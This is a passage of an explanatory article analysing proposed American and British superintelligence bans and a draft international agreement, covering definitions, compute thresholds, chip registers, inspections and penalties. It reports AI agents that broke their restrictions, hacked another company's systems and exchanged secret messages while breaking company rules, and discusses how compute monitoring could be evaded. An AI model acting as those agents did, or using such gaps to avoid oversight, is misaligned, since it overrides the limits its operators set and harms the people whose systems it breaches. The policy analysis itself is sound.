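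The bill also forbids precursor abilities, including the capacity to automate AI research or "greatly" accelerate it. Schlangen cites an estimate published in early November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen notes that the ban on the capacity to "automate" research has no such qualifier. Astra belongs to the same generation of models and would probably fall under this clause.

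The clause on hacking would also cover existing systems, since OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems by July. The clause on deception may be the broadest of all. Any chatbot that can write a convincing scam email or bluff at poker has the capacity to deceive humans, and chatbots could do that in 2023. A court might decide that Congress meant only systems that mislead people on their own initiative. Even then, agents that sent each other secret messages while breaking company rules would come close to meeting the definition.

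It is less clear whether the ban would cover Astra because of its ability to help people make weapons. The sponsors note that people have recently used AI to create new viruses, which shows that some AI can help with such work but not how much Astra would help an amateur. The answer also depends on the user's skill, because a model may greatly help a novice without helping a trained chemist. Training Astra to refuse dangerous questions would not be enough to exempt it, since a model that refuses may still have the ability.

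Whether Astra can modify its own functions depends on how OpenAI or a customer sets it up. A model does not normally change its internal numbers while it answers questions, but an agent can change how it works if it is able to rewrite its instructions or edit the software that runs it. The July agents broke the restrictions on them, but the sponsors' account does not mention any attempt to resist being shut down by OpenAI.

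The bill would make a system illegal if it had even one forbidden ability, and Astra very probably has at least two. Schlangen concluded from the sponsors' own statements that today's leading models would be illegal too. The sponsors said in their September press release that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list. Schlangen objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, even if they have done no harm.

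The sponsors could reply that governments often restrict things before they cause harm, especially when the harm might be enormous. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. The sponsors might also say that existing models could remain, because the department would supervise the removal of their dangerous abilities. That would be difficult because the same abilities have ordinary uses. A model that can find security holes to fix can also find them for an attacker, and a model that speeds up ordinary programming will speed up the programming of new AI. A version of Astra without these skills would be a much weaker product.

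Schlangen is right that the wording would take today's strongest models off the market until somebody can control them, even if the sponsors think that worth doing. If the sponsors don't want this, they need to rewrite the list. If they do, they should say so plainly, because voters who hear about a ban on superintelligence will not expect to lose the chatbot they use at work.

### Supporters and critics

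Several employees of AI companies and outside experts endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out extremely well or disastrously, and that nobody should take that risk. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only in a personal capacity, thought the current path would most probably end in an existential catastrophe and said a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future".

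Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, made the ban's permanence one of his main complaints. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) liked much of the proposal. He agreed that the country needs an AI agency, which he had recommended to the Senate in 2023, and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, until people understand much better how to regulate AI and make it do what they intend. But he thought a permanent ban by the United States alone went too far.

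Marcus was responding to the announcement, nearly three weeks before the full text appeared, but the final bill kept the permanent ban. The October 2025 statement at least described the conditions for ending its prohibition. Even if researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, the American ban would stay in force until Congress passed another law. Supporters may find that reassuring, since an elected legislature would decide, not a panel of experts. The sponsors can respond to the complaint that the United States would be acting alone by pointing to a clause that directs the government to seek international agreements.

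The Alliance for Secure AI, an American advocacy group, took a position close to Marcus's. It shares the sponsors' fears but would not endorse their bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable deal between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to end the race.

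Casar argues against voluntary measures by saying that no other industry works that way. In the September 3 release, he complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". A milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, was also before Congress that day. The news site Common Dreams reported that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced it. Under the bill, a federal standards agency would publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. The bill has support from both parties, and because its guidelines are voluntary, it would not have required OpenAI to do anything differently in July.

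### Prospects, and a narrower bill

Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and Cappelletti noted that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules for AI. Trump opposed the idea behind it, telling the United Nations that week that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

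Casar had already begun talking about a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. In early November, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. In a podcast interview released on November 11, he said that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even attract Republican votes. He wanted the restriction to last until people have better control of the situation, which would make it more like a pause than the permanent ban he proposed in September.

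When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. That bill does little to explain it, because according to Schlangen it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. If the skinny bill simply reused the clause on automating AI research, it would still outlaw today's best models, because they seem to have the ability it would forbid.

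Casar could avoid this by banning an activity instead. A law might forbid laboratories from letting AI systems choose, design and train their successors without people making the main decisions, but allow anyone to use the same systems for accounting or medical research. Larkfield could then go on selling its chatbot but could not have ten thousand copies of it develop the next one. Engineers already use AI to write code and plan experiments, so the law would have to specify how much of the work people must still do themselves. That limit would be hard to set, but the law would affect only a few large laboratories, not hobbyists who run downloaded models.

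## What would the ban proposed in the British Parliament forbid?

On September 8, 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel told MPs that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control, and called it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

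According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), Parliament lists the measure as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. The campaign group ControlAI calls its full draft the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The two seem to match in substance. Both would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligence, and the definition that Pinsent Masons quoted when Sobel introduced the bill differs from the draft's in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". But an MP can introduce a bill of this kind with little more than a title and supply the full text later, so the clauses below are from ControlAI's draft.

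### A definition based on effects

The draft defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The system need not have done any damage or be cleverer than a person at anything else.

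The draft joins the four authorities with "and", so a defence lawyer could argue that a system must be able to overcome all of them. A court would probably decide that one is enough. The list leaves out Parliament, the courts, banks and power companies. A system that could shut down the electricity grid would count only if it could do so by getting round the police or another listed body, which a prosecutor could probably show. But almost any successful hacking tool gets round the police in some sense, so only the words "serious damage" to national security separate a superintelligence from ordinary criminal software.

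The ban would also apply to the British state, so the armed forces could not build such a system. Like the American bill, the draft sets no condition for lifting the ban.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

The draft also restricts three kinds of precursor. The first is resources, which initially covers only compute, meaning the capacity of chips made mainly for AI work. Large suppliers of compute would have to keep a register of their customers, but the draft sets no compute threshold, so a company could train a model of any size.

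The draft calls the second kind "precursor skills", and there are four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into doing serious harm to themselves or others
- acquiring money
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots

A skill counts only if the system can use it "independently", with no person meaningfully in charge of the important steps. Under the draft, a person who only supplies resources or carries out the system's instructions is not in charge. The clause on manipulation excludes speech and opinions that the European Convention on Human Rights protects, so it would not cover a chatbot that only changed people's minds about tax.

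The clause on money is broad. It covers any ability to control assets or earn revenue "sufficient to acquire infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources", and a few pounds could be sufficient because they would rent a server. A London bank that improved a trading program might be developing a precursor skill, even though the bank supplied the capital. The definition also requires the skill to indicate that superintelligence is near, and the bank could argue that better trading does not.

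Anyone who deliberately made a model materially better at one of these skills would be committing the main offence of developing superintelligence, which carries a sentence of up to life in prison. The home secretary would also have to prescribe precautions against accidental improvement, such as filtering the training data. A system would not be illegal merely for having these skills, which is the biggest practical difference from the American bill, which would ban possession of any system with a forbidden ability. Under the British draft, people could go on using today's models, unless the home secretary issued an emergency order against one that had become a material risk to national security.

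Developers would still find the limit severe. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement by Britain's AI minister on the day before Sobel's speech, cited government tests of the longest hacking tasks the leading models could reliably complete. The length of these tasks had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too, even if its developer does not intend it. If each new general-purpose model is a material improvement in hacking, the draft would stop most frontier development in Britain unless developers found a way to improve programming without improving hacking.

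The third kind of precursor is an "accelerant", a research goal that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The draft names one, automated AI research and development, and bans work on it outright.

### A company whose agents design training methods

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary chatbot company, has an office in Leeds where 200 AI agents look for better ways to train its next model. On Monday an engineer gives them the goal of reaching the same accuracy with less compute. The agents think up methods, try them on small models, keep what works and build on it. The engineer reads the results on Friday.

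Larkfield has not built a superintelligence, so it has not broken the ban on deploying or operating one. But it has probably committed an offence under the clause on accelerants, which covers AI systems that carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". The clause's list of examples includes choosing training methods. An agent has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the methods and no person specified or approved them before each material stage of the work. Larkfield's agents meet both conditions. The draft also treats such work as helping to develop superintelligence, which is a second offence. Larkfield can't defend itself by showing that it wanted to cure diseases or followed a voluntary safety code.

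The company could try to stay within the law by having the engineer approve every method before the agents test it. The agents would then lack material autonomy, even if they did nearly all the thinking. But the draft does not define a "material stage", which might be each experiment or each month's plan. It also does not specify how carefully the engineer must review the methods. Human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count under the clause on skills, but the clause on accelerants has no such wording. An engineer who approved 40 proposals in five minutes might therefore satisfy the clause on accelerants. Parliament could easily close this loophole, and would need to, because competition would push companies towards the quickest approval the law allowed.

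Approval would not protect Larkfield if the new method made its model materially better at hacking. The draft would then presume that the company had run a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. To convict it of recklessness, a prosecutor would still have to show that Larkfield ignored the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. Extra precautions would count in the company's favour only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence, not to contain it safely. That rule reflects ControlAI's view that nobody could contain superintelligence, but it would also discourage the confined experiments that Dean Ball thought necessary to test whether anyone could.

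Larkfield could instead move the project to Dublin. The draft covers work only if a substantial part of it takes place in the United Kingdom. Organisational steps count as part of the work, so the managers might have to move too. Larkfield could then sell the model to British customers, unless the model was itself a superintelligence.

### Effects or human-level performance?

The British test and the American bill's main test, of whether a system beats people at most tasks, give different answers for some systems:

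| System | Test of effects (British draft) | Test of performance (American bill) |
|---|---|---|
| A program that can only break into military networks | Covered, if it could seriously damage national security | Not covered |
| A model that beats professionals at most office work but is poor at hacking, manipulation and weapons design | Probably not covered | Covered |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Not covered | Not covered |
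| A model slightly below human level that runs as ten million coordinated copies | Covered, if the copies together could overwhelm the authorities | Probably not covered |

AlphaFold already does one task better than any scientist. In a debate published in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer who sits in the House of Lords, recommended a Google DeepMind scale that rates AI against human abilities and separates narrow systems from general ones. He said that AlphaFold is a narrow superintelligence on that scale. A law based on performance therefore has to specify how general a system must be, while a law based on effects would not cover AlphaFold anyway because it poses no military threat.

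The British test fits the fear behind the bill more closely than a performance test does, but it would be harder to use in court. A jury would have to decide whether the police or the intelligence services could stop a particular system. The best evidence would be about weaknesses in Britain's defences, which the government would want to keep secret. The answer for the same system could also change over time, because a program that could defeat the police this year might fail next year against better-protected networks. Experts can at least run a performance test's chosen tasks in public and compare results. The American bill's second test, on disempowering humanity, raises the same difficulties as the British one.

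Since developers cannot be sure in advance whether a model will meet either test, most of the practical restrictions in both countries would come from the rules on precursors, which depend heavily on decisions by ministers and officials. Under ControlAI's draft, the home secretary could add skills and accelerants if both Houses of Parliament agreed. The detailed precautions for developers would become law unless either House voted them down. The home secretary would have to publish the evidence for them, including evidence that they went no further than necessary, and review it at least every six months.

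### The kill switch and the letter

Sobel and ControlAI had worked together on a smaller measure, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it. It would have let a minister order data centers to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The amendment defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", so a system would have needed all three abilities to qualify. The amendment would not have stopped anyone from building such a system. The later draft has similar emergency orders, but they apply to whoever develops or operates the AI, not the data center.

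On September 11, three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. Stan reported that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell signed, as did the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. The idea appeals across parties, but the signatories were only about one in twenty members of the two Houses. Sobel wrote of belonging to a larger coalition of over 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules on the most powerful AI, a position someone could hold without wanting a ban.

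### Why the government refused

The government said the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day Sobel introduced the bill that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. A Foreign Office minister gave the fullest reason on September 28, in a written answer to Goldsmith (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain prefers its existing regulators to deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", so that a medical regulator, for example, handles medical AI.

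That is a reasonable way to handle a faulty diagnostic tool, but a poor answer to Sobel's concern that a system could be dangerous before anyone outside the laboratory uses it. The word "most" allows exceptions, and by the end of November the government seemed to be looking for some. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister read MPs a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that AI might come to advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute described this as highly uncertain.

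Burnham responded with four principles. People must stay in control of AI, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI should be a force for good. None of these is a ban. But the institute warned about the same activity that the accelerant clause would forbid, so this government would find a narrower bill on automated research easier to accept than Sobel's. Casar reached a similar conclusion about the US Congress that month.

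### What happened on November 13

The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on November 13 but did not take place. The Commons agenda that day listed 22 private members' bills, and Sobel's was not one of them, according to UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026).

A place on the list would probably not have helped. The Commons sets aside only a few Fridays a year for such bills, and the first one or two bills usually take up all the time for debate. The rest can go forward only if no MP objects. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) shows MPs shouting "Object" to one bill after another, and each being postponed to another Friday. Without the government's help, a single opponent can therefore block a bill that has 70 supporters. Sponsors know this, and often introduce such bills to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent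 AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out. Sobel did fairly well by that measure, since the bill obliged ministers to explain why they would not support a ban.

### Other countries

ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but the only other bill that Pinsent Masons could name in September was the American one. Other British parliamentarians have focused on an international agreement. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer whom ControlAI supports, asked the government about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). In October Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, called for both an agreement and restrictions at home, according to Mansfield's *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (2026). ControlAI's draft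 would legally require Britain to seek a worldwide ban and to convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year to discuss it.

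## How could a government detect a forbidden project?

The American and British bans depend on what an AI system can do, which nobody can measure until the system exists. To stop a project earlier, a government would have to monitor the specialised chips, electricity and skilled people needed to build the system. Chips are the easiest of these to count, and Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built their draft international agreement around them.

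### MIRI's limits in numbers

The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors runs from 10^22 FLOP. Both rules depend on its limit of 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites, because a forbidden run on so few chips would take years.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. In practice developers get perhaps half of that, since chips spend time waiting for data. Sixteen H100s therefore perform about 8 × 10^15 operations per second (16 × 10^15 × ½). At that speed, 10^22 operations take 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10^24 take about four years. Scher and colleagues give half those times because they assume an 8-bit format, which doubles the speed.

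The same calculation works for known models. Scher and colleagues cite estimates for two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations.

| Training run | FLOP | On 16 chips | On 1,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
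| MIRI's monitoring threshold | 10^22 | 2 weeks | 6 hours | 3 minutes |
| MIRI's ban threshold | 10^24 | 4 years | 23 days | 6 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 12 years | 10 weeks | 17 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 16 years | 3 months | 22 hours |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 20 years | 4 months | 28 hours |
| A run of 10^26 | 10^26 | 400 years | 6 years | 23 days |

The ban threshold of 10^24 operations is low. A training run of that size costs about a million dollars, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the threshold by mid-2025. Larkfield's existing chatbot is 50 times over it. Since such models have caused no catastrophe, one could argue that the limit could safely be higher. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which predates GPT-6 Astra, accepts that the leading models of the time were not yet dangerous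 in the relevant sense. But it points out that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. MIRI also expected an agreement to be a year or two away, by which time the same amount of compute would produce a better model. The paper compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right response is to brake, though this comparison will mainly persuade people who already believe the danger is real.

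### Registers of chips and cloud customers

A government can find most AI chips through sales records, which begin with a few firms. Nvidia designs the vast majority of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

ControlAI's draft of the British bill shows how a legal register might work. The home secretary would designate the main suppliers of compute, starting with those that provide a large share of the national total. Each would have to record who its customers are, how much compute each one gets and what it is for, "so far as is known to the provider". At set intervals it would also report its total capacity, the share going to each large customer and any important changes. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to tell the home secretary if it knew or suspected that someone was using its chips for an offence under the act. Giving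 false information to hide something would be a crime.

Suppose Larkfield rents 20,000 H100s near London for four months and tells the supplier that it is modelling the weather. An official could calculate from the register that the chips can perform about 10^26 operations in that time, enough to train a very large model. But the register can't show whether Larkfield told the truth. A company that only runs an existing chatbot for millions of users might rent just as many chips. Because the draft sets no compute threshold, the official would also have to decide how much compute is suspicious.

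The register would work less well for a laboratory with its own data center. The home secretary could make the laboratory report its capacity, but it would have no customers to list, and the duty to report suspicions is designed for suppliers that are separate from their users. The draft also doesn't require suppliers to check a customer's identity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed stronger duties for American cloud companies, which would have to look for fraud and report customers who fit a government high-risk profile. An earlier plan from ControlAI required customer checks at any data center above 10^17 operations per second, about 100 H100s.

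Smuggled chips will not appear in any register. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them in one place could pass MIRI's ban threshold in an afternoon.

### Reports of training runs

Under MIRI's plan, a developer who wants to train a model with more than 10^22 operations must first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors check that the training uses only approved methods. They can ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the training if the model shows worrying abilities.

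Reports will not directly reveal a secret project, because they come only from people willing to make them, but they give inspectors something to compare with the chips' activity. If a site has declared two training runs and its chips have done enough computation for five, inspectors have reason to demand an explanation. California's law on frontier AI relies more heavily on developers' disclosures, and the California State Assembly's analysis called the law "very light-touch".

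MIRI's draft also makes a case easier to prove. It presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors need to show only how large the training run was. British inspectors who found a huge unexplained run would still need evidence of its purpose or the risk it created.

### Power and site monitoring

An H100 AI chip draws about 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling, and its substations, power lines and waste heat show up in satellite images. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use similar amounts of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting those too, in case someone has converted one into a data centre. A cluster of 16 chips is much harder to detect this way, because it draws only about 11 kilowatts, a little more than a powerful electric shower.

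Scher and colleagues expect governments to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search becomes quite difficult below 100. Their timetable has the largest sites under watch on the first day, those above 1,000 chips by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are a problem because they are hard to see from outside but could reach 10^24 operations in three weeks to eight months. Sales records and informants would matter most for finding them. MIRI admits that its 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

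An electricity meter shows that chips are busy, but not whether they are training a new model or running an existing one, which MIRI's plan would allow. With current methods, training moves far more data between chips than running a model does, so inspectors can measure network traffic or require cables too slow for training. They can also rerun some of the declared work and check whether the results match. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training and running a model are distinguishable now but may become less so as the methods converge. If inspectors could no longer tell them apart, MIRI's fallback is to switch the chips off, which would also end their lawful use.

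### Inspections and tests of a model

The British draft would let inspectors enter business premises, copy records and demand explanations. They could visit companies that already have duties under the act, or anyone the home secretary reasonably suspects of developing superintelligence or automating AI research. They could not enter private homes. An inspection can establish things that a satellite image can't, such as whether a warehouse contains chips and what is in its logs, but only if someone already suspects that warehouse.

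Inspectors could also require a company to let them operate and test its AI system. They could forbid the company from watching the tests or keeping the questions, and the home secretary could publish only general conclusions. This secrecy is useful because a developer who knew the test could train the model to pass it.

Testing is the only one of these methods that directly measures what both bills ban, but it comes late. Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, since a model that fails to break into a test network might succeed with better instructions or more time. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that standard tests often miss important abilities and that it is hard to turn a score into a level of risk. ControlAI's draft sensibly treats test results as evidence of a forbidden improvement, but not conclusive evidence.

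If the test reveals a forbidden model, officials then have to delete it. According to Barnett, proving that every copy is gone is an unsolved problem. Ordinary training already spreads copies across many chips, and even the largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### Whistleblowers

A large secret project needs researchers, technicians, suppliers and people to install the cooling, and any of them might reveal it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. The agreement they propose would protect informants and their families from retaliation, and they suggest offering money and asylum. They rate whistleblowers as only somewhat useful for finding chips at home, but more useful for checking on other countries, where inspectors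 have fewer ways to look.

The British draft would create anonymous channels for reporting to law enforcement, make retaliation a crime and give immunity to people who report in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the offence. But the immunity only covers prosecution "under this Part", which deals with enforcement, and the ban on developing superintelligence is in a different part. A court might read the clause broadly enough to cover violations of the ban, but an engineer who helped train the model would need more certainty before reporting it, so Parliament should correct the wording.

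Whistleblowers can report only what they know, so they are more likely to expose a decision to break the law than what a model is doing unobserved. For example, no protection for informants would have helped OpenAI notice its agents' break-in at Hugging Face any sooner.

### How quickly do compute limits go out of date?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* expresses the effect of better training methods and data as "effective compute", which is the compute used multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods become three times as efficient, a training run of 10^24 operations achieves what once took 3 × 10^24.

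Several estimates put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about three or four times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of them, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrives at 3.5. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead measures how much less compute later models needed to reach a given score on an index of AI tests. It found a weighted average of 60 times a year and a median of 16, and it forecast about 20 for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

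Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers the 60-fold figure an overestimate. Later models are more likely to have been trained specifically for the tests, or on the test questions themselves, so their scores can rise faster than their real abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute, and the fastest yearly improvement it found was 16 times the slowest. A government should therefore plan for a wide range of rates of improvement.

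How long a limit lasts depends heavily on how fast training efficiency improves. If a model took C operations to train, the limit is L, and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, an equally able model will fit under the limit after log(C/L) ÷ log(r) years. Larkfield's chatbot took 50 times as many operations as the limit allows, so its C/L is 50.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | An equal model fits under 10^24 after | 16 chips could train it in a year after |
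|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 16 times | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 60 times | 1 year | 1.3 years |

Governments could not keep lowering the limits for long. At the slowest of these rates, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after a year and to a fifth of a chip after four. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then the law would cover some home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they don't think anyone should.

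A ban might slow this trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured gain in efficiency to methods that help larger models more. If that is right, efficiency improved partly because companies kept building bigger models, and a small hidden project would see smaller gains than average.

### What training limits miss

Developers can improve a finished model by training it further. MIRI would allow up to 10^23 operations of further training on models that predate the agreement. DeepSeek made R1, which reasons at length before it answers, by training V3 further. Rounded estimates of the computation used to train the two models differ by 10^24 operations, ten times MIRI's limit, though the true difference may be smaller. The 16 chips that anyone could keep unmonitored would reach the limit in about five months, so the plan depends on people obeying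 the law to stay under it.

A user can also get better results from a model without further training, by letting it reason for longer or by running it many times and choosing the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this means training compute no longer indicates how capable the most advanced models are, and that a training threshold can serve as a first screening but not as the whole system. Barnett's partial answer is that dangerous amounts of such use may also require a large data center that is already monitored. Monitoring would then help detect a model that needs thousands of chips to become dangerous, but not one that is dangerous on a few.

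Training a model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few are enough to run it, so anyone who has downloaded a published model can use it in secret. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the models already released. For the same reason, fully enforcing the American bill's ban on possessing systems with forbidden abilities would mean searching private individuals' computers. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across many small sites. Barnett suggests tighter limits on the memory of unmonitored chips and watching for unusual network traffic, but expects skilled opponents to evade some of these measures.

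### Limits on research

To address better training methods, MIRI proposes restricting the research that produces them. The draft agreement would cover work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on training methods that escape monitoring and on better AI chips. Officials would classify each kind of restricted work as either monitored or prohibited. Even teaching, funding or publishing prohibited research would be illegal. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue.

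Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This is more practical than it sounds because there are few leading researchers. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a new approach might need only a few of these people and ordinary computers.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but argue that it is necessary here because a single discovery can upset the whole system. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. Their agreement would sacrifice some useful AI, and they acknowledge the objection that a government could abuse its power to track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of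 superintelligence. This is a serious reply if superintelligence is close, but it is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent. Dean Ball's complaint about the October 2025 statement also applies, because work on controlling a model often requires the same techniques as work on improving it. MIRI would permit exceptions for safety evaluations, but officials would have to decide which work qualifies.

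The system would also become much weaker once AI did the research because, as Barnett notes, rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective. Larkfield's 200 research agents in Leeds would appear in a supplier's records as ordinary use of an existing model, and each of their small experiments might stay below 10^22 operations. British inspectors would probably learn of such work only from the company's own logs or from the engineer who supervises it.

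## Who would be punished, and would the penalties stand up in court?

The British draft and the American bill would both punish individuals as well as companies, for recklessness as well as intent. The British draft has the longer maximum sentence, but the American bill has harsher penalties for companies.

### The penalties

| | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Up to 20 years in prison | Up to life in prison |
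| Companies | Forced dissolution | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and further daily fines |
| The AI system | Officials supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence | After a conviction, the court must confiscate the model and normally have it destroyed |

Cappelletti reported that the American maximum penalty would apply only "in some cases". Sanders and Casar would also punish attempts to break or evade the ban. The "corporate death penalty" would dissolve a company, cancel its charter and end its business permanently, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

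A court cannot easily undo the dissolution of a company. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm collapsed. Three years later the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had not made clear to the jury that it could convict only if the firm had known it was doing wrong. By then almost nothing was left of the firm. A law that dissolves companies for recklessness, under untested definitions, would risk destroying a company whose conviction is later overturned.

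The British fines have the same ceiling as those in the Online Safety Act 2023. If Larkfield had annual worldwide turnover of £730 million, its main fine could reach £73 million. The daily fine, up to 5% of average daily turnover, could add £100,000 a day. A fast-growing company might pay that and carry on, but ControlAI's draft also treats each day of a continuing offence as a new offence. A prosecutor could therefore argue for another £73 million every day, which would make the daily fine pointless. Parliament would need to clarify whether each extra day should bring a new main fine or only the daily one.

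Among the lesser offences, hiding information from the home secretary or obstructing an inspector could bring two years in prison, and ignoring the required safety precautions could bring a fine. The draft attaches this fine to the wrong subsection, but Parliament could easily correct the mistake.

### Who could be charged

The British draft covers anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, and anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to it. This would include a chief executive who ordered a forbidden project and an engineer who ran it. An investor who insisted on the project might also be liable, though a pension fund that only held shares probably would not. Judges would have to consider each person's role and seniority, so a junior engineer should get a shorter sentence than a director. The American bill is harsher on investors because it forbids funding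 a banned system.

The British draft puts chip suppliers at risk, perhaps by accident. It requires a court to confiscate any hardware relevant to the crime, with no exemption for hardware that belongs to someone else and no procedure for an innocent owner to object. If Larkfield committed its offence on 20,000 rented H100s, the supplier could lose chips worth about $600 million, even if it had kept proper records and suspected nothing.

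The draft British ban would also bind the state. Most British laws that bind the state protect government departments from prosecution and let a court declare their conduct unlawful instead, but this one contains no such protection. Sanders and Casar's summary forbids any "person or entity" from building superintelligence but does not mention government laboratories. American courts usually presume that "person" excludes the federal government, so Congress would have to say so explicitly to bind the Pentagon.

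### An accident in the laboratory

Suppose Amara, a researcher at Larkfield's office in Leeds, trains a model to find and repair software faults. Partway through training, a routine test shows that the model can break into twice as many practice networks as before with nobody guiding it, an ability she didn't want it to have.

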